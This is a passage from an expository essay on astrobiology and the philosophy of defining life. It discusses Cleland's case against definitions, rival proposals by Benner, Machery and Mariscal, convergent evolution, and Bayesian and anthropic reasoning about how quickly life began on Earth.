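Smith's comparison is a good one, but it also supports Cleland, because the rough concept of a planet was easier to apply to planets around other stars than the official definition was. Astronomers found the first exoplanets using the rough concept, before there was an official definition. When the International Astronomical Union defined "planet" in 2006, it required a planet to orbit the Sun. Taken literally, that excludes all 6,000 known exoplanets, and the Union has a separate working definition for those.

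### Fire, crystals, viruses, mules and a rabbit

In *The Quest for a Universal Theory of Life*, Cleland traces most modern definitions of life to two functions that Aristotle considered basic to it, nutrition and reproduction. Metabolic definitions derive from nutrition. On the related thermodynamic definitions, life builds or maintains order by releasing heat and waste into its surroundings. Evolutionary definitions derive from reproduction, with Darwin's theory added.

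Each type has trouble with familiar cases. The table applies them literally.

| | Metabolic | Thermodynamic | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Alive | Alive | Not alive |
| Growing crystal | Not alive | Alive | Not alive |
| Virus outside a cell | Not alive | Not alive | Disputed |
| Mule | Alive | Alive | Not alive |
| Lone rabbit | Alive | Alive | Not alive |

A flame takes in fuel and oxygen, gives off carbon dioxide and water vapour, and keeps its shape while molecules stream through it. A crystal becomes more ordered as it grows and passes heat to the liquid around it. We can easily exclude both by adding conditions, such as requiring metabolism to use enzymes inside a membrane. But Cleland and Chyba point out that anyone who dismisses a counterexample as unimportant is using a criterion that was not in the definition. Here the extra criteria come from cells on Earth, where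 we can already recognise life without a definition.

NASA uses a definition from the biochemist Gerald Joyce: "Life is a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution." Darwinian evolution requires things that reproduce and have heritable differences that affect how many offspring they have. This excludes fire, because the size and colour of a new flame depend on its fuel and air, not on the flame that lit it. Viruses evolve quickly but need a cell to copy them, so whether they are alive depends on how strictly one reads "self-sustained".

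Mules are almost always sterile, and a lone rabbit cannot reproduce. The biochemist Daniel Koshland told the story of the rabbit in *Science* in 2002. Scientists at a meeting had agreed that the essence of life was the ability to reproduce, until someone pointed out that, by this definition, one rabbit is dead but a male and a female together are alive.

A defender of NASA's definition can reply that it applies to populations, and that the mule and the rabbit are alive because they belong to a population or descend from one. Cleland and Chyba suspect that separating "life" from "living entities" in this way is an ad hoc move to save the definition. But there is an independent reason to separate them, since no single organism undergoes Darwinian evolution, just as no single molecule of water freezes. The mule and the rabbit are therefore fairly weak counterexamples.

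Cleland and Chyba use an idea from the physicist Freeman Dyson as a counterexample to the 1990s definition of life, which requires Darwinian evolution. Dyson suggested that the first cells might have been bags of proteins that metabolised, grew and divided before anything like DNA existed. Their offspring would have resembled them only roughly, and Darwinian evolution needs more exact copying. Few researchers think life on Earth began this way, but if a probe found such cells in Europa's ocean, biologists would be unlikely to call them lifeless because they didn't fit the definition.

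Machery (2012), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, argues that people who trade counterexamples to definitions of life, including Cleland and Chyba, rely on the everyday concept of life even when they claim to want a scientific definition. He thinks that anyone who wants to define life must choose between the everyday concept and a scientific one, and that defining the everyday concept is impossible while defining a scientific one is pointless.

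His evidence that a definition is impossible comes from psychology. People recognise typical members of a category more quickly and reliably than unusual ones, which would be odd if they were checking each case against a definition. If "murder" meant "kill" plus further conditions, people should take longer to process it than "kill", but experiments by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and his colleagues found no difference. Psychologists have several rival theories of everyday concepts, almost none of which treat concepts as definitions.

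Machery is right that intuition could in principle be wrong about mules, as it was about bats. But Cleland's argument does not depend on intuitions about odd cases. A definition that correctly classified every object on Earth as living or nonliving could still fail on Saturn's moon Titan, and only a theory tested on more than one kind of life could give anyone confidence that it wouldn't.

### A definition with a theory inside it

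The chemist Steven Benner rejects premise 1. In *Defining life*, he argues that any definition is connected to a theory that gives it meaning. On his view, scientists who define life do more than describe how people use a word. He debated this with Cleland in an online exchange that began with *Universal Theory of Life, a debate* (2021), where he offers what he calls a "definition-theory".

Benner observes that adding energy to a nonliving mixture of organic molecules usually produces tar, a brown sludge of useless products, while living things use energy to make more of themselves. His theory is that organic matter can acquire the properties we value in life only through Darwinian evolution, which he reduces to three requirements: the system must replicate, it must make errors, and those errors must be replicable. Crystals and fires often meet the first two, but the third is rare, and he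 thinks it distinguishes life from everything else.

Benner's wording is a considerable improvement on NASA's. He drops "self-sustained" for the purposes of his research, which removes the main difficulty about viruses. He also answers the objection that a space probe can't wait for something to evolve. Chemists, he says, can examine the molecules in a sample and work out whether they could support evolution.

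Cleland calls Benner's proposal attractive but its name an oxymoron. Her main complaint is that one sentence leaves too much unsaid. For example, computer programs can replicate with replicable errors. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual world in which programs copied themselves with changes and competed for memory, and he considered them alive. Benner could exclude such programs by requiring a chemical mechanism, but he would then have to explain which chemistry qualifies and why. His proposal also does not explain how living things sustain themselves, whereas molecular theory does explain why ice floats. Cleland thinks it is at best comparable to Lavoisier's discovery that water is a compound, which was a promising first principle for a theory that others still had to build.

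Suppose someone finds Dyson's protein cells, and they feed, grow and respond to their surroundings without ever having evolved by Darwinian means. If Benner's sentence is a theory, the cells refute it, but if it is a definition, they are not life and would not count against the sentence. Benner presents his claim that evolution is the *only* route to such properties as a theory, and taken that way, it is compatible with most of what Cleland says. She worries about the word "definition" because it allows people to protect a theory from the discovery that would overturn it.

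### Definitions as tools

Smith argues on more practical grounds that scientists will use definitions of life whatever philosophers tell them, so they should do so openly. The Viking mission supports his view. Because nobody had chosen "no organics, no life" as a definition, nobody had examined its weaknesses before it helped to decide the result. Smith also doubts that biologists should aim for conditions that settle every case, since they get a lot of work done with words like "species" and "gene", which have no such conditions either.

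Bich and Green (2016), in *Is defining life pointless?*, make a related case for what they call operational definitions, which link criteria for life to theoretical models and to things that researchers can do and observe. These definitions are not meant to mark the boundary of a natural kind. A team trying to build a simple artificial cell might require a membrane, a metabolism and a molecule that carries hereditary information. The team could use these criteria to decide what to work on next and to judge the result, even if living things somewhere lack one of the three.

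The title of their paper alludes to the second half of Machery's dilemma. Machery accepts that a science may succeed in defining life for its own purposes, but he expects different sciences to end up with different definitions. Researchers on the origin of life want a permissive one that covers things simpler than any modern cell. People who claim to have created life in a computer need a strict one, because meeting a lax standard would prove little. A definition that requires observing evolution could be applied in a laboratory but not by a lander on Mars. Machery sees no good way to decide which of these definitions would tell us what life really is. He is sympathetic to letting each field use its own, though, so he disagrees with Bich and Green less than the word "pointless" suggests.

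Cleland thinks that a definition of life is more likely to hinder than to help the discovery of unfamiliar life. The history of giant viruses shows how a definition can hinder discovery. For about a century, biologists had identified viruses partly by their ability to pass through filters that stop bacteria. In 1992, researchers investigating an outbreak of pneumonia in Bradford, England, found a giant virus in a cooling tower and took it for a bacterium because it was too big to be a virus by this standard. A team in France recognised it as a virus only in 2003. The standard delayed the discovery but did not prevent it, and biologists abandoned the standard once they saw the evidence.

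Instead of definitions, Cleland recommends tentative criteria that pick out candidates for further study. A tentative criterion differs from an operational definition that scientists state openly and are willing to revise mainly in what happens to a sample that fails. A researcher who applies the definition strictly records "no life" and moves on, while one using a tentative criterion may keep studying the sample if it is strange enough. Smith's open definitions would work almost as well if researchers remembered that the definitions were provisional.

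### Life as one individual

In "Life and life only", the philosopher Carlos Mariscal and the biologist Ford Doolittle argue that "Life", with a capital L, refers to a single historical individual consisting of the last universal common ancestor and all its descendants. Everyone discussed so far has instead treated "life" as the name of a type of thing. Many philosophers of biology already think of species as individuals. On this view, an animal is a tiger because of its ancestry rather than its stripes, so a striped animal that evolved on another planet would not be a tiger.

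This proposal handles the hard cases well. The mule and the lone rabbit are part of Life because their parents were, while fire and crystals are not, however much they resemble organisms. Whether viruses belong depends on where they came from, which biologists can investigate.

If Life begins with LUCA, the last universal common ancestor, it excludes LUCA's ancestors and any neighbours whose lines died out, even though they may have had the same genetic code and much the same chemistry. Moving the starting point back to the origin of the lineage would include them, but we would then have to say when that lineage became alive.

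The larger problem is for astrobiology. A Martian microbe with an independent origin could not be part of Life, whatever it was like. Mariscal and Doolittle would let people call it "life" with a small l if it resembled Life in ways that interested them, but they think there is no fact about which resemblances matter. Scientists could still look for complex evolved systems on other worlds without arguing about whether those systems counted as life, and Mariscal and Doolittle think the search might go better as a result.

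Cleland wants to keep the general concept of life. She argues that if scientists replaced it with terms from the biochemistry of organisms on Earth, they could no longer ask whether something strange on another world was a new form of life.

Another reply is that a thing can be an individual and also belong to a kind. The Sun is a single object, and for most of its history nobody on Earth knew that it was a star. Someone who insisted then that "the Sun" was just a name would have been right, but would have missed one of the most important facts about it. Mariscal and Doolittle may likewise be right that Life is an individual, but that wouldn't settle whether it also belongs to a kind.

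### If life is not a natural kind

Premise 2 is the least secure part of Cleland's argument, and she and Chyba admitted in 2002 that it might be false. Experts disagree about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most researchers accept that life is a natural kind, while Cleland reports that most philosophers of biology have come to think that life has no unified nature.

In her 2019 book, Cleland argues that life cannot be defined, whether or not it is a natural kind. If it is, no definition can capture it. If it isn't, there can be no universal theory of life, because there is nothing for the theory to be about.

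The second half of this dilemma doesn't quite work, because bachelors are not a natural kind and "bachelor" still has a serviceable definition. If life is like that, people can define it by agreement, and Cleland and Chyba said in 2002 that the definition would then be a matter of linguistic choice. It could not answer the scientist's question about what life is, because there would be no answer to discover.

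Most of astrobiology's daily work would carry on. A microbe with DNA in Europa's ocean would count as life on any sensible convention, and finding it would be just as exciting. Chemists could still study how molecules begin to copy themselves. A concept can also be scientifically useful without a sharp boundary. The philosopher Dupré, who does not expect life to have a definition, uses storms as an example of a process without clear edges. Meteorologists call a tropical storm a hurricane once its winds reach about 119 km/h. They chose that number for convenience, and the physics of storms does not depend on it.

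The N = 1 problem, that Earth's organisms may not be representative of life, presupposes that living things share some underlying nature. If "life" covers systems with nothing deep in common, as "jade" covers two unrelated minerals, then finding more examples would not reveal a general truth about it. There might instead be several natural kinds, such as systems that metabolise and systems that evolve, which happen to coincide in every organism we know but could each have their own theory.

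Cleland thinks it is far too early to conclude that there is no universal theory of life. Immanuel Kant despaired of there ever being a Newton of biology, but physicists before Newton had also failed to find a general theory of motion. They explained motion by impetus, an active force inside a moving body. Newton succeeded because he instead used inertia, a body's passive resistance to changes in its motion. Biologists may also be using the wrong concepts. Cleland calls scepticism about a universal theory potentially self-fulfilling, because biologists who decide that none exists will not look for better concepts.

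That is a good reason to keep looking for a universal theory, but it is not evidence that one exists. The evidence would have to come from other origins of life. If several independent biospheres shared features that could not be explained case by case from their chemistry and environments, premise 2 would look very plausible. If each biosphere needed its own explanation, the sceptics would probably be right.

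## What can be generalised from one biosphere

Nobody knows whether a second biosphere will ever be found, so biologists have to decide from one example which features of life on Earth to expect elsewhere. One example is sometimes enough. A metallurgist who finds that a single pure sample of copper melts at 1,085 °C has learned the melting point of all pure copper. But even many examples can mislead. Europeans had seen many swans, all of them white, before a Dutch expedition found black ones in Western Australia in 1697.

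In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to support a generalisation, when at other times thousands are not. The answer depends on what people already know. Copper atoms are alike in every way that affects melting, so any pure sample should melt at the same temperature. Seeing thousands of white swans was not enough to show that all swans are white, because no theory implied it and people knew that chickens vary in colour.

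Testing one lump of copper can establish the melting point of other lumps, but not their shape or weight. Similarly, some features of life on Earth may hold for all life and others may vary, as colour does among swans, so biologists have to assess each feature separately.

Take the handedness of amino acids. Let $u$ be the probability that some law of nature makes all life use the same hand, and suppose that without such a law each biosphere is equally likely to use either. The probability that a second biosphere matches ours is then

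$$u + \frac{1-u}{2}.$$

If $u$ is 0.9, that is 95%. If $u$ is 0.1, it is 55%, hardly better than a coin toss. Studying more organisms on Earth doesn't help us estimate $u$, because they all inherited the same hand.

### Accidents that every organism inherited

In her book chapter *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life* (2019), Cleland argues that the problem of generalising from one example of life (the N = 1 problem) is more than a logical technicality, because biochemists have established that life could have been built from different molecules. In her article *Is a General Theory of Life Possible?* (2013), she calls this positive evidence that known life may be unrepresentative.

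Some of that evidence comes from laboratories. Chemists have got ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, to accept amino acids outside the standard twenty. Benner's team has made a genetic system with twelve letters instead of DNA's four, as Gronstal reports for NASA's astrobiology programme. In 1992 chemists built an enzyme of the AIDS virus entirely from right-handed amino acids, and it worked, though only on mirror-image targets. These experiments show that the alternatives function, but not that evolution could easily have reached them.

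Some features of the molecules used by life on Earth are not accidents. *Xeno Amino Acids* (2023) reviews whether another origin of life would use amino acids as ours does. It finds that they are probably readily available and a plausible choice for unfamiliar life. There are fairly clear reasons why organisms on Earth use amino acids with the shortest possible backbone and only one side chain. Nobody knows why life prefers the left-handed form, though many explanations have been proposed.

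Why organisms share a feature determines what biologists can infer from it. A US National Academies report considers several explanations. If the feature reflects the conditions in which life started, chemists would have to work out what kinds of life could have started in the different conditions of other worlds. If it reflects only common ancestry, biologists could infer little from it about unrelated life.

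### Judging a claim by its reasons

Although Mariscal regards Life as a single historical individual, he is less cautious than Cleland. In his chapter of Dick's *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (2015), he argues that biologists can already justify some claims about life anywhere. He tests a claim by asking what reasons support it and whether any of them is an accident of Earth's history.

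He applies this to the claim that all life uses the standard genetic code. Organisms on Earth share the code because they inherited it, and it needn't have been the best available. *The Network Effect*, a course chapter from Georgia Tech, compares shared biochemistry to the internet's protocol, TCP/IP, which beat rivals such as DECnet and AppleTalk because everyone gained from a common standard, not because it was inherently superior.

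Mariscal cites an estimate that the standard genetic code is more robust than 99.97% of alternatives. But there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways just to reshuffle the twenty amino acids among the existing groups of codons, so the remaining 0.03% would still include some 700 trillion codes. Unrelated life is therefore unlikely to use the same one.

Mariscal is more confident that all life stores hereditary information digitally, as a string of distinct units. If you photocopy a poem repeatedly, each time from the latest copy, specks build up until nobody can read it. A typist who retypes the poem each time avoids this, because a smudged "e" is still recognisably an "e". Any organisms that must pass on information faithfully for millions of generations face the same problem, whatever planet they live on. Some inheritance on Earth seems to be analogue, so the claim is only that life needs a digital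 process somewhere. The argument would not cover Dyson's imagined protein cells, because their copying is only rough.

Mariscal's rule is that a claim applies only as widely as the least general reason supporting it. Reasons based on logic and mathematics apply most widely, followed by those based on the laws of physics and chemistry, and then those based on the principles of evolution. Reasons based on accidents of a planet's history apply much less widely. He defines universal biology as the study of generalisations that rely on evolution but not on accidents of Earth's history.

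The rule can divide a single fact into a universal part and a local one. Large predators are rare because organisms lose energy at each step of a food chain. On Earth, very roughly a tenth of the energy passes to the next step, so 1,000 units in plants become 100 in grazers and 10 in the animals that eat them. The loss follows from thermodynamics and should occur in any food chain, but the fraction that passes on depends on the organisms and could be quite different elsewhere.

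Cleland challenges this confidence with an analogy. A biologist who had to work out what mammals are from zebras alone might pick out hooves and stripes, and disregard mammary glands because only the females have them. Mariscal replies that only common ancestry unites mammals, so they are a poor model for universal principles. The biologist could still infer that vision is an adaptation, and that similar creatures under similar pressures would have something like it.

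That reply shows that people can know some things about life elsewhere before they have a theory of life. It doesn't remove Cleland's worry about such a theory, since the zebra example shows how easily someone could build one around the wrong features. The weak point of Mariscal's method is that it relies on noticing every local assumption in an argument, and some may be hard to notice when all known organisms fit them.

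### Candidates for universal features

Applied to features that biologists often propose as universal, Mariscal's rule gives roughly the following ranking.

| Feature | Reason that doesn't depend on Earth's history | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Energy flow | Ordered systems decay without a supply of energy | Very strong |
| Natural selection | It follows from reproduction with heritable differences that affect reproduction | Strong for life that reproduces this way |
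| Compartments | Molecules in open water drift apart | Good for some enclosure, weak for a fatty membrane |
| A polymer that stores information | A few kinds of unit can spell any number of messages | Good, though other stores are conceivable |
| Left-handed amino acids | No agreed reason | None beyond Earth |

The need for a flow of energy is the safest feature to generalise to all life, but also the least informative, since hurricanes need it too. Natural selection follows almost logically once its conditions hold, but they may not hold for all life. Gronstal quotes the geobiologist Kenneth Nealson as suggesting that life elsewhere may not need Darwinian evolution. Nealson would prefer to define life by complexity and energy.

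The argument for compartments also involves selection. If a molecule floating in open water makes something useful, the product drifts away and helps rival molecules just as much. A compartment keeps the product close to the molecule and its copies, so selection can favour that molecule. A pore in a rock could do this as well as a membrane. Geometry limits the compartment's size. A sphere of radius $r$ has $3/r$ units of surface for each unit of volume, so a cell twice as wide has half as much surface to feed each unit of volume.

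Polymers are well suited to storing information because a chain of 100 units, each one of four kinds, has 4¹⁰⁰ or about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first genes were patterns in clay crystals instead, and nobody has ruled out such alternatives for life elsewhere.

### The repeating charge in DNA

According to Benner's "polyelectrolyte theory of the gene", described in Primordial Scoop's *Synthetic Biology Suggests a Universal Sign of Life* (2021), all genes in water, on any planet, have a repeating charge. In DNA, this charge comes from the phosphate groups that link each sugar in the backbone to the next, each of which is negatively charged. The charge could also be positive, and it need not come from phosphate.

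A population can evolve only if its genetic molecule can still be copied after a mutation changes its sequence. Most large molecules would not meet this requirement. Changing one of the roughly 150 amino acids in a haemoglobin chain can make the protein clump, which causes sickle-cell disease. A molecule that clumped when one letter of its sequence changed could not serve as genetic material.

Benner and Hutter (2002) explain in *Phosphates, DNA, and the Search for Nonterrean Life* that repeating charges along a strand repel one another, which keeps the strand stretched out so that it can serve as a template instead of folding up. The volume of a typical uncharged chain grows with its length to the power of about 1.7, compared with 2.3 for one highly charged chain they cite. Making the chain ten times longer therefore multiplies its volume by about 50 if it is uncharged and about 200 if it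 is charged. The two backbones of a double strand also repel each other, so the strands meet along the edges farthest from the backbones, where the letters pair by simple rules.

DNA's charge influences its behaviour so strongly that the sequence of its bases has little effect. *De Novo Nucleic Acids*, a review of synthetic alternatives to DNA, notes that strands of the same length move through a gel at the same rate whatever their sequence.

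Benner's group reached this view through experiments begun in Zurich in 1985. Drug developers wanted uncharged versions of DNA that could cross cell membranes and block the RNA of disease genes. The standard model of DNA gave no reason to think that removing the charge would matter. The group replaced the phosphates with sulfones, which are uncharged groups of similar shape. A two-letter strand, GC, paired with a copy of itself almost exactly as natural RNA does, but the strand AU did not. A four-letter strand stuck to its own copies although none of the letters matched, and an eight-letter strand folded so firmly that it unfolded only at about 80 °C. Changing a single letter could alter whether a strand dissolved or how it reacted, and Benner and Hutter remark that they had turned DNA into a kind of protein.

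The hardest case for the theory was peptide nucleic acid (PNA), which Peter Nielsen, Michael Egholm and their collaborators had invented in 1991. PNA has no charge, yet it pairs by DNA's rules and often binds more tightly. Benner and Hutter admitted that PNA might disprove their theory, but answered that it works at lengths of around twenty letters and clumps when it is longer. They predicted that every uncharged version of DNA would fail at some length. Such a limit would matter because most genes have hundreds or thousands of letters. But the prediction doesn't specify the length, so a supporter could respond to any success by asking for a longer strand.

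Arangundy-Franklin, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *A synthetic genetic polymer with an uncharged backbone chemistry*, reported a more demanding test of the theory that genetic molecules need a charged backbone. In their polymer, a small uncharged group replaces the charged oxygen on each phosphate. They engineered an enzyme to copy DNA into this polymer and copied the information back in a separate step. Starting from random sequences, they then evolved strands that bind to a particular protein. Brown and Brown (2019), in *Curtailing their negativity*, called this the "first tenable challenge" to the theory. Philipp Holliger, who worked on the experiment, wrote in *Genetic function without charge* that a strict requirement for charge may be an oversimplification.

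The uncharged polymer in the experiment carried information and underwent selection, but it had to be copied through DNA, a charged polymer, to produce each new generation of strands. Benner's theory concerns molecules that can support evolution without such help. Still, the experiment suggests that a repeating charge may be a large advantage rather than a strict requirement.

The theory also does not cover life in the liquid methane of Titan, where a highly charged polymer would not dissolve, and it applies only to life that evolves by Darwinian means. Benner (2023), in *Making Operational the Polyelectrolyte Theory of the Gene*, takes it as an axiom that life evolves this way, but Nealson does not. Still, chemists can test the theory by making alternative genetic molecules, without waiting to find an alien gene. This gives it a considerable advantage over claims supported only by the fact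 that all organisms on Earth share a feature.

### Replaying the tape of life

Similar features have sometimes evolved separately on Earth, which biologists call convergent evolution. For example, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (marine reptiles of the dinosaur age) descended from different land animals, but both evolved flippers. If a feature has evolved repeatedly on Earth, perhaps it would evolve on other planets too.

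In *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, and playing it again. He argued that nobody could have predicted which early animals would survive, and that a replay would produce a radically different world. He thought humans would probably not reappear in a thousand replays.

Gould thought that replaying the history of life was an impossible experiment (Blount and colleagues, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, 2018), but biologists have since performed small versions of it. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor and kept them in identical conditions. After about 31,000 generations, one population began feeding on citrate in the presence of oxygen. When Zachary Blount and Lenski restarted evolution from frozen samples, the ability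 evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had evidently made it easier for the ability to evolve, which is the kind of dependence on history that Gould had in mind.

Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, doubt that such studies reveal much about changes over hundreds of millions of years. Convergence covers those timescales, but they argue that it counts against Gould only when the lineages are independent in the right way. *Anolis* lizards on different Caribbean islands have repeatedly evolved the same body types, but they are close relatives that started with very similar genes and patterns of growth. Some biologists and philosophers took this repetition as evidence against Gould, though he expected repetition that results from shared genes and patterns of growth, which could easily have been different.

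A large number of repetitions can therefore mislead. Insects and spiders have evolved to resemble ants more than seventy times, but this says nothing about a planet without ants. The formula for correlated observations, used earlier for species with a common ancestor, shows how quickly the count can shrink. With a correlation of 0.5, seventy origins are worth just under two independent ones, while three origins with a correlation of 0.1 are worth two and a half. (Nobody has measured these correlations, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

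The classic examples of repeated evolution often involve close relatives, according to *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* (2015), an analysis of published cases. Stayton (2015), in *What does convergent evolution mean?*, writes that biologists define and test for convergence inconsistently, which weakens their inferences about the limits of evolution.

Powell and Mariscal recommend asking how specific a repeated feature is, how independent its origins were, and how widespread the conditions for it are. The biologist George McGhee predicts that any large, fast swimmers in Europa's ocean would look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. He is probably right if he means only that they would be streamlined, because water resists movement there as it does here, but Gould would have agreed with that. The evidence for a closer resemblance is poor. Squid, for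 example, are streamlined but otherwise look little like a porpoise.

Eyes are better evidence against Gould. Camera-type eyes, with a lens and a retina, evolved separately in vertebrates, molluscs and some jellyfish, and a few single-celled organisms have something similar. The laws of optics are the same everywhere. One objection is that very different animals use related genes, such as *Pax-6*, to start building their eyes. Powell and Mariscal reply that *Pax-6* triggers the process without determining the features that make the eyes alike. They are less certain about the light-sensitive cell, which may have evolved only once. If its origin was a fluke, eyes could be rare on other planets even though they evolved repeatedly on Earth.

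*The laws of life*, in Physics Today, suggests that what biologists call convergence is often just the effect of physical laws. On that view, optics is the reason to expect eyes elsewhere, and their repeated evolution on Earth confirms that natural selection can produce them. Convergence provides no such evidence about DNA, proteins or carbon, because every lineage started with all three.

### What one example proves

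A single example proves that something is possible. Life on Earth shows that the laws of nature allow matter to grow, reproduce and evolve, and that carbon compounds in water can do it. No calculation of how improbable life is could overturn that. One example can also refute a general claim, as microbes that grow at 122 °C disprove any rule that life cannot grow above 100 °C.

Life on Earth proves only that life of its kind is possible. Silicon-based life and life in liquid methane may also be possible, but nothing on Earth demonstrates it. Knowing that life is possible also doesn't tell us how often it arises, just as one winning lottery ticket shows that a ticket can win but not whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million.

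## What one case says about how common life is

Life appeared early in Earth's history, and scientists have often inferred from this that life starts easily. Similarly, if a lottery winner had won in her first week of playing, people would suspect that the lottery was easy to win.

The Earth is about 4.54 billion years old and had oceans by about 4.40 billion years ago, according to *Beyond the Drake Equation* (2023). The oldest generally accepted evidence of life, left by microbes in Australian rocks, is 3.48 billion years old. Older candidates are more controversial. If life could begin only through an extraordinary accident, it would be odd for it to begin so soon on a planet that should stay habitable for animals past the age of five billion years. The geologist Abigail Allwood concluded in *Nature* in 2016 that life is "not a fussy, reluctant and unlikely thing".

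### What observers are bound to see

A survey of passengers on the six o'clock train would find that all of them got up before six. It would reveal very little about when people in the town get up, because the late risers aren't on the train. This kind of bias is called a selection effect. When it comes from the observers' own existence, it is called an observer selection effect.

Nobody can look out from a planet where life never started. If life had begun on only one planet in the whole universe, that planet's astronomers would see one living world, just as we do. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, put numbers on this. Suppose the universe has $N$ suitable planets, each with a probability $p$ of producing observers. The probability that there are any observers at all is

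$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Suppose each of a million planets has an independent chance $p$ of producing observers. The chance that at least one does is practically 1 whether $p$ is one in two or one in a thousand, so we can't tell from our existence which value is right. Our existence counts against a hypothesis only if it puts $p$ well below one in a million. If $p$ were one in a billion, the chance of any observers would be only about one in a thousand.

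Some philosophers think existence is much better evidence than that. Under the self-indication assumption, you should favour hypotheses with many observers, because they give you in particular more chances to exist. Brewer and colleagues show that, under a similar rule, a prisoner who had spent her whole life in a cell could become 99.9% confident that more than one suitable planet in a thousand has life, merely by noticing that she exists. They find this unacceptable, so they also include the probability that, of all the observers in the universe, she is the one doing the reasoning. A larger population makes it more likely that she exists somewhere but less likely that she is the one reasoning, and the two effects cancel.

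An observer can learn more from her surroundings than from the fact that she exists. The Sun is a yellow star, although small red stars are far more common. If 99% of all observers lived near red stars, only one in a hundred would see a yellow sun, whereas if half did, one in two would. Our yellow sun therefore favours the second hypothesis by 50 to 1. Brewer and colleagues add that this reasoning counts individuals, so yellow stars might have the same number of inhabited planets as red ones but larger populations.

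When life began on a planet affects whether anyone is there yet to observe it. On Earth, evolution took nearly four billion years to get from the first organisms to humans. If it always takes about that long, planets of the Earth's age where life started late have no observers yet. Observers on planets of this age would therefore all find that life started early, however rare life is.

### The early start in numbers

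Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, use a simple model in which life on a young planet with the right conditions has the same chance of starting each year. If the rate is $r$ starts per billion years, the probability that life has not started after $t$ billion years is $e^{-rt}$, so the probability that it has started is $1 - e^{-rt}$.

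Let $a$ be the time within which life started on Earth, and $b$ the longest delay that would still have left enough time for observers to evolve by now. Since we exist, life must have started within $b$. The probability that it started within the shorter time $a$, given that it started within $b$, is

$$\frac{1 - e^{-ra}}{1 - e^{-rb}}.$$

Take $a$ as 0.3 billion years and $b$ as 3 billion (round numbers chosen for illustration).

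| Rate per billion years | Life starts within 0.3 billion years | Life starts within 3 billion years | First, given the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.0030 | 0.030 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000030 | 0.00030 | 0.10 |

The second column would apply if observers could exist whether or not life had started. The early start would then favour a rate of 10 over a rate of 0.01 by about 317 to 1, and over slower rates by even more. The last column accounts for the selection effect, which reduces the advantage to about 9 to 1.

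The last column never falls below 0.10. If life is very unlikely to start but does so within the three billion years, it is about equally likely to start at any moment in that period, so the chance that it starts in the first tenth is about one in ten. No value in the column can exceed 1, so the early start can favour a fast rate over a slow one by at most 10 to 1, even if the slow rate would produce life only once in the observable universe.

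The conclusion to draw from 9-to-1 evidence depends on what you thought beforehand. You multiply your earlier odds on the fast rate, called the prior odds, by 9. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the fast one a probability of about 90%. A chemist who had put the odds at 1,000 to 1 against the fast rate, because even the simplest cell is so complicated, should now give it a probability of only about 1%.

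A calculation can also depend on an unstated assumption about prior odds. In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded from life's early start that its probability of arising on a suitable planet was above 13%, with 95% confidence. Spiegel and Turner found that Lineweaver and Davis's method implicitly treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset. That assumption gives an 87% chance that the figure is above 13% before any evidence is considered. In *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, Brewer (2008) argued that the early start was some evidence that life is common, but compatible with life having begun only once in the history of the universe.

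Spiegel and Turner preferred a prior that gives equal weight to each factor of ten, because nobody knows even the rough size of the rate. With $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 3 billion years, and rates from a thousandth to a thousand per billion years, the probability of a rate below 1 fell from 50% to about 12%. This result depends on the lower limit of a thousandth, which was arbitrary. If the range goes down to 10⁻²², which they equate with roughly one origin in the observable universe, the same formula leaves more than a third of the probability below 1.

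Their values for $a$ and $b$ were also uncertain. In one of their cautious cases, life took up to 0.8 billion years to start and had only 0.9 billion years to do so, which made the early start worth just 1.1 to 1. The model also assumes the rate was the same on all Earth-like planets. If it varied, observers would tend to find themselves on planets with unusually high rates, and the Earth would be a poor guide to the rest.

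### Kipping's odds

Spiegel and Turner had to guess how long evolution needs to produce observers. In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) estimated this time together with the rate at which life starts. He then compared two extreme hypotheses: that life starts almost at once on a planet like the early Earth, and that it usually doesn't start in the time available. To give the second hypothesis its best chance, he also assumed that intelligence evolves very slowly, which makes the selection effect as strong as possible.

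His result is simple enough to derive. Let $T$ be the time for which the Earth can support beings like us, about 5.3 billion years from the first oceans, and let $t$ be the time from the first oceans to the first evidence of life. If life and intelligence are both very slow, all pairs of dates that fit into $T$ are equally likely. The probability that life starts within $t$, and that intelligence then takes as long as it did here, give or take the uncertainty in when life began, is $2t^2/T^2$. If life starts at once, only the second condition matters, and its probability is $t/T$. Dividing one by the other gives odds for the fast hypothesis of

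$$\frac{T}{2t}.$$

Kipping calls these odds a minimum because they would be higher if intelligence evolved more quickly. He updated them in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025). Abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter.

| Earliest sign of life | Billions of years ago | Billions of years after first oceans | Minimum odds for a fast start |
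|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Australia | 3.47 | 0.94 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Layered microbial mats in Greenland | 3.7 | 0.70 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in an Australian zircon (disputed) | 4.1 | 0.30 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Estimated age of LUCA | 4.2 | 0.20 | 13 to 1 |

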